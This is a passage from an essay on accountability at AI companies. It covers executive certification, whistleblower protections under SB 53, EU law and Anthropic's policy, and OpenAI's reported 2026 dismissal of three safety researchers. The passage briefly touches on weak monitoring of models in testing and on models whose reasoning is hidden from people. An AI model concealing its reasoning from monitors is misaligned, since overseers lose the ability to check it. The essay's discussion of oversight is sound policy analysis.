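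Certification therefore suits AI better for now. An executive can certify that the filters covered every route to the model on a given date, or that a team received 20% of a stock of chips, without any agreement on how safe a model must be. The company should still pay the fines and compensate victims, since few individuals could, and the board should decide whether to stop a release. Fines alone won't deter the richest executives, since $5 million is 0.025% of a $20 billion stake. Only prison or a ban from the industry would matter much to them.

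### People who can report a breach

Executives can answer only for breaches that somebody discovers, and employees are usually the first to know. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so they don't help much when a company breaks a voluntary promise. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

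SB 53 grants part of this. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

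But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks. An engineer in operations who noticed that contractors had no filters might have to rely on general employment law. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention journalists or outside safety groups.

EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about dangers to public health or safety. Since Anthropic's listing, Sarbanes-Oxley has also protected its staff if they report securities fraud, which could include lying to investors about safeguards.

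Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches of its policy from retaliation. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer, and a complaint about the officer also reaches a director. The board hears about reports every quarter, including unconfirmed ones. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. It "may" also tell the public, but doesn't have to. The company also rules out non-disparagement terms (bans on criticising an employer) that would discourage anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. This clearly improves on the exit agreements OpenAI was using when its Superalignment team complained about compute.

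A channel for raising safety concerns is of little use if the person who receives them can ignore them. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This account comes from an October 29, 2026 letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats, led by Representative Casar, which cited The New York Times and was reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI had required an executive to answer such warnings in writing and copy the answer to the safety committee, it would now be easy to identify who took the risk.

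### The dismissals at OpenAI

The same letter included questions about three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI had fired about four weeks earlier. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, according to an NPR story on KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

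The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

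OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It said that staff weren't allowed to use Signal for this, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. They also agreed with the three that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor models.

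The researchers say that the reasons were pretexts and that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. None received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been urging companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

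The public evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting the designs of its models, and a disappearing message can't prove whether anyone leaked a secret. The three may also have broken rules that the company would have overlooked in less outspoken employees. OpenAI had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, and The Information reported that both had spent time on safety work.

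SB 53 might not help the three much. It probably doesn't protect their messages to Greenblatt, because he was outside both the government and the company. Balesni also says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Those conversations are more likely to count as protected reports, but he would still have to show that they contributed to his dismissal.

Whoever is right, other employees have good reason to be nervous, because they can't tell which conduct led to the three losing their jobs. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Such fear would also weaken OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors, who depend on staff to tell them where to look. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may talk to auditors, which would protect secrets as well as staff.

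The assessors depend on OpenAI for access, even though it can't fire them. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke of Apollo Research complained publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving his team the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

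The House Democrats asked Altman to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. OpenAI may be unable to answer fully in public without revealing secrets or private employment records. It could instead let an independent lawyer, acceptable to both sides, read the investigation file and interview the people involved. The lawyer could then publish whether the evidence supported the company's reasons, without revealing the secrets.
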